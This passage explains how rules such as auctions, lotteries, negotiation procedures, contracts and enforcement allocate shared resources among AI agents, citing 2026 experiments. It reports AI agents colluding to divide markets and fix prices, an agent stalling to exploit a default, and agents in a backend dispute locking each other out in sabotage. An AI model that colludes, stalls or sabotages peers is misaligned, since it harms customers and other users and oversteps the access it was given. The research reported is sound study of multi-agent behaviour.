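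A strict priority order can keep the least important job waiting forever. Schedulers often prevent this by raising a job's priority as it waits. This guarantees that the job will eventually run, but it delays some jobs that are more important.

In a second-price auction for one place, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a job is worth 3 points to its user and the highest rival bid is 2. Any bid above 2 wins and costs 2 points, so bidding less than 3 saves nothing and risks losing. If the highest rival bid is 4, the user can win only by paying more than the job is worth. So bidding the true value is the best strategy whatever the others bid, as long as they don't act together.

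Arbitration can encourage exaggerated demands if the arbitrator splits the difference. Suppose two users are dividing six places. One proposes three each, and the other demands all six. The midpoint gives the second user four and a half places rather than three, so it gains by exaggerating. An arbitrator can discourage this by promising to adopt one of the two proposals unchanged, because an extreme demand will then probably be rejected.

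### Nine jobs, six places and three rules

Suppose the nine agents each have their own user, and the machine runs six jobs a night. As before, a job is worth 3 points to a user in group A, 2 in group B and 1 in group C.

Suppose group C's agents submit to the queue first, then group B's, then group A's. In the lottery, the machine draws six jobs at random. In the uniform-price auction, which extends the second-price auction to several places, the six highest bids win and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, groups A and B win, and each winner pays 1 point.

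| Rule | Total value | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 9 | Group A |
| Lottery | 12 on average | Any three users |
| Uniform-price auction | 15 | Group C |

The queue's total depends on which agents are fastest, and it would reach 15 if group C's agents came last. Value doesn't affect the lottery, which gives every user two runs in three nights on average. The auction has the highest total, but it leaves out group C every night as long as the values stay the same.

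Whether users should prefer the auction depends on what happens to the money it collects. The next table shows what each user can expect per night after payments.

| | Lottery | Auction, owner keeps the money | Auction, nine users share the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User in group A** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| **User in group B** | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| **User in group C** | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

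No user does better than in the lottery if the machine's owner keeps the money, but if the nine users share it equally, groups A and B gain and group C loses nothing. The coordinator could raise the total but had no way to compensate group C, and sharing the money equally solves that problem.

However, sharing the money creates a new way to cheat. A user in group C who bids 1.9 still loses but raises the price from 1 to 1.9, which increases each user's share of the money from 0.67 to 1.27 points.

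The auction also measures a job's value by what its user will pay, so a wealthy user with a trivial job can outbid a poor user with an urgent one. If all nine agents work for one laboratory, they don't need payments. They can report what their jobs are worth, and the laboratory can run the six most valuable.

### Bargaining on a simulated power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares bargaining with two more structured procedures. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to agree on how to run diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid for one evening hour. One agent acted for a program that minimises costs, so it aimed to run the generators and discharge the batteries. The other acted for a program that builds up reserves, so it aimed to save the diesel and charge the batteries. Neither agent had to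 reveal its objectives.

The agents either negotiated directly, went through a mediator agent, or sent proposals to a program that calculated a weighted average. The program gave an agent more weight as it moved closer to the previous average. For example, suppose two agents propose 0 and 10 units, so the average is 5. The first then moves to 2.5, which halves its distance from the average and doubles its weight. The new average is

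(2 × 2.5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 3 = 5

With equal weights, it would have risen to 6.25, so the first agent would have lost by conceding. The weights remove that penalty, but they don't stop an agent from exaggerating its opening demand. If the second agent had started at 20, the first average would have been 10. The experiment did not test this, because each agent opened with the preferred settings a tool had calculated for it.

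The table shows each side's average success over 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible result for that side and 0 is the worst.

| Procedure | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Weighted average | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three procedures gave both sides a better result than the midpoint. The cost agent mostly gave up the diesel generators, which mattered less to it, and in return kept some of the battery power. Splitting the difference on each device would not have produced this trade.

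Poudel and colleagues conclude that direct negotiation was the most efficient procedure but the least consistent and least fair, and that more structured procedures were less efficient but more consistent and fairer. The averages support only part of this conclusion. The gap between the two sides' averages was 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the weighted average, and it was larger with the mediator. Any extra unfairness in direct negotiation must therefore have occurred in individual trials, with different sides coming out ahead in different trials.

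In one trial, the weighted-average procedure reached its ten-round limit without agreement because the reserve agent almost stopped making concessions. The last average then took effect. An agent that benefits from the current average could exploit this default by waiting for the rounds to run out.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Allocation rules decide who gets a place, while other mechanisms let agents choose but change what they gain from taking too much. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms of this second kind in social dilemmas with two or three agents. The agents ran on six models, in every combination, and each was told to maximise its own points.

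The earlier example, in which two agents each claim half or all of a machine, shows how the mechanisms work. Each agent gets 5 units if both claim half, and 1 unit if both claim all. If only one claims all, it gets 10 units and the other gets nothing.

- Repetition: the same agents play again and again, and can punish each other. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, and an agent that claims everything once faces a rival that does the same from then on. The agent can expect 10 units in the first round and 4 in the later ones, compared with 25 if both keep claiming half.
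- Reputation: partners change every round, but each agent can see how its new partner has behaved towards others.
- Mediation: agents can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator claims half for both if both delegate, but claims everything for an agent that delegates alone. Refusing to delegate then earns at most 1 unit against an agent that delegates, instead of 5.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. For example, anyone who claims everything might have to pay the other agent 6 units.

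The contract turns the payoffs into the following, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 claims half | Agent 2 claims all |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 claims half** | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 claims all** | 4, 6 | 1, 1 |

Claiming half is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

All four mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish agents, but their results differed widely in practice. The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0%, where everyone acts selfishly, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more.

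| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models removed what little cooperation there was when no mechanism was in place, but once a mechanism was added, it favoured the models that cooperated well, because cooperating then earned more. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, by contrast, copying successful users made large groups more selfish.

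Reputation did worst, and giving agents a more detailed record of their partners' past made it less effective. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

Contracts had the highest average, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%. Contracts also require something that agents can transfer, such as money or computing credit, and a patient can't easily transfer part of the benefit of an urgent appointment.

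### Enforced rules and voluntary norms

A platform can enforce a rule either by making violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or by detecting and punishing them. For example, a machine could accept jobs only from the six agents on tonight's rota, or it could accept every job and later exclude agents that submitted on their night off.

Punishment deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In the version of the nine-agent example where an overloaded machine finishes three jobs, an agent that submits on its night off has a three-in-seven chance of an extra run. The platform therefore has to catch more than 43% of violations if the penalty is one lost run, or more than 21% if it is two. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other penalties that suit AI agents, such as taking away tools, shared memory or communication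 channels.

A voluntary norm, by contrast, may exist only as a sentence in the prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of norm with enforcement in a simulated market. Two agents each ran a company and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. They could raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market between them. Collusion is a real risk when agents sell things. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices through public listings.

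In the simulated market, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. In the third version, a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and imposed penalties that the agents knew about in advance. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs (five of 90). The program never changed the agents' decisions directly, so the effect came from the incentives and the agents' knowledge of the rules.

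By contrast, a paragraph in the prompt was enough to end the deadlocks among the philosophers' agents. Those agents shared a goal and, unlike the companies in the market, none of them could gain by breaking the rule. A voluntary norm can therefore be enough when agents only need to know what to do, but a norm that requires them to give something up usually needs enforcement.

Enforcement can also help honest agents that make mistakes. In the group orders studied by Paliskara and colleagues, blocking orders while messages were unread prevented many failures that did not come from selfishness.

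A platform enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones, and it can punish only what it can observe. The communities that Ostrom studied dealt with these problems partly by making their own rules and monitoring each other. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the agents similarly proposed and voted on contracts and mediators before the system enforced them.

The agents also must not be able to change the rules. In Anthropic's conflict over the backend, the agents had enough access to lock each other out, so any of them could have removed a restriction set on that machine. A platform that gave only one agent permission to change the backend would have prevented the sabotage, but it still would have had no basis for choosing among the three languages.
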